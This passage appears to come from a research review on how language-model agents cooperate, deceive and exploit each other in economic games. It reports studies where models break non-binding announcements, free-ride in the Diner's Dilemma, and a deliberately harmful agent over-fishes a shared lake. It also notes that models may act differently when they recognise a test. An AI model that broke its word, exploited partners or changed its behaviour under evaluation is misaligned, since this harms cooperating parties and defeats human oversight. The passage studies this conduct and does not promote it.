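| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 3 of 15 |

The last column covers scenarios where the best first move had a slightly lower immediate payoff but revealed more about the partner, as when Ana cooperates with Ben to see whether he reciprocates. Claude Sonnet 5 almost always chose the move with the higher immediate payoff. Indifference to information doesn't explain this, because the model bought a test in 29 of 32 scenarios where the test wasn't worth its price. In seven pairs of similar scenarios, it bought a useful audit every time but never chose to learn the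 same kind of thing by working with the partner.

An agent can act badly even when it knows the correct probabilities. In 24 of the scenarios, Chu and Huang also gave the models the exact probabilities implied by Bayes' rule, so the models only had to choose an action. GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six mistakes but made three new ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six of its eight but made five new ones.

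### When do models break their word?

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) reported on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick playing six games in groups of five. In each of ten rounds, every agent wrote a private plan, announced what it would do and then acted. Announcements were free and not binding.

No model was consistently honest or dishonest. GPT-5.2 broke its word 96.7% of the time in one game and 15.3% in another. Claude Opus 4.6 never did so in a game where everyone's reward depended on the lowest effort in the group, but did so 61.9% of the time in a game where one member had to make a sacrifice for the rest. In the games where models broke their word most often, more than 90% of the breaches already appeared in the model's private plan, though a written plan may not be what determines a model's choice.

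The clearest exploitation occurred in the Diner's Dilemma, in which five friends split a restaurant bill. Each does better by ordering an expensive meal, but all score 3 if everyone orders a cheap meal and only 2 if everyone orders an expensive one. A single Llama agent averaged 0.82 among four GPT-5.2 agents, who averaged 2.37, and 0.02 among four Claude agents, who averaged 2.62. The gap appeared in the first round and lasted through the tenth, although the agents saw every outcome and rated each other's trustworthiness after each round.

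Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama treats announcements as commitments while the other two models treat them as mere talk. Consistent with this, Llama did worse when it spoke last, after hearing everyone else. But Llama agents grouped only with each other announced expensive meals and ordered cheap ones almost every time. Ordering cheaply may therefore be partly a habit, which selfish partners can exploit whatever they announce. The Llama agents in these groups scored 2.99 each, so a high rate of broken announcements does not necessarily mean that agents are exploiting each other.

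An agent can give a high trust rating to a partner that is not kind. When GPT-5.2 and Claude played together, both at first promised to order cheap meals and then ordered expensive ones. Within a few rounds, they were truthfully announcing their expensive orders. Their trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to 4 on a five-point scale, even though each kept scoring 2 when they could have scored 3.

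Deception can do more damage when partners share something that they can destroy. Kumar and colleagues had five agents fish from a lake holding 100 tons, where the remaining stock doubled each month up to that limit. Catches of 10 tons each would have kept the lake full. When four ordinary agents were joined by one that had read about exploitative users, none of the 15 groups lasted the full twelve months. The fifth agent took an average of 23 tons in the first month, and when it promised to limit its catch, it exceeded the limit 82% of the time. When the fifth agent had read about helpful users instead, 14 of 15 groups lasted all twelve months. The experimenters made the agent harmful on purpose, so the results show what one such partner could do, but not how common such partners are.

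### Do toy games say anything about advanced agents?

In November 2025 Cecilia Elena Tilli argued in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* that simple games reveal little about how language models would behave in real dealings. The games leave out most of what matters in those dealings, and models have probably read about the famous games in training. Irrelevant details of wording can change a model's choices. A model that isn't good at pursuing goals may cooperate out of incompetence, which would give false reassurance about its more capable successors. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test.

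There is strong evidence that wording affects how agents play. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy et al., 2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large in repeated games in English and Vietnamese. The language sometimes affected their strategies as much as the choice of model did. Those models are now old, but the 2026 results on stated goals show that one sentence in the prompt can still make a seemingly cooperative agent free-ride.

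Tilli proposes studying the properties that make agents cooperate or fail to. Her list includes altruism, spite, the ability to judge who is trustworthy, assumptions about strangers, whether agents keep commitments even when doing so disadvantages them, and how easily others can exploit them. Researchers would measure each property with many different tasks and separately study how it affects interactions between agents. They could still use games to test predictions, by putting together agents with a mix of properties they expect to lead to cooperation.

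Much of the 2026 work uses games in roughly this way. Yan and colleagues used chains to measure what a model assumes about strangers. Kumar and colleagues changed what models had read about people and then observed what happened to a shared lake. Experimenters can also use games to expose false reassurance by removing every good reason to cooperate and seeing whether the model still cooperates, as in the games with zero risk. What Abels and colleagues inferred from one game generally helped predict choices in another, often better than the model's instructions did. This is some evidence that choices in games generalise, though only between short games of a similar kind.

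The complaint about incompetence is also weaker than it was in November 2025, at least for the best models, because GPT-5.6 Sol got a near-perfect score. But in the shared-pool game, GPT-5.6 Luna was the only model that gave nothing when giving was pointless, and it also took the most advantage of generous partners. If other models become strategic in the same way as they grow more competent, some of the cooperation that researchers now observe could disappear.
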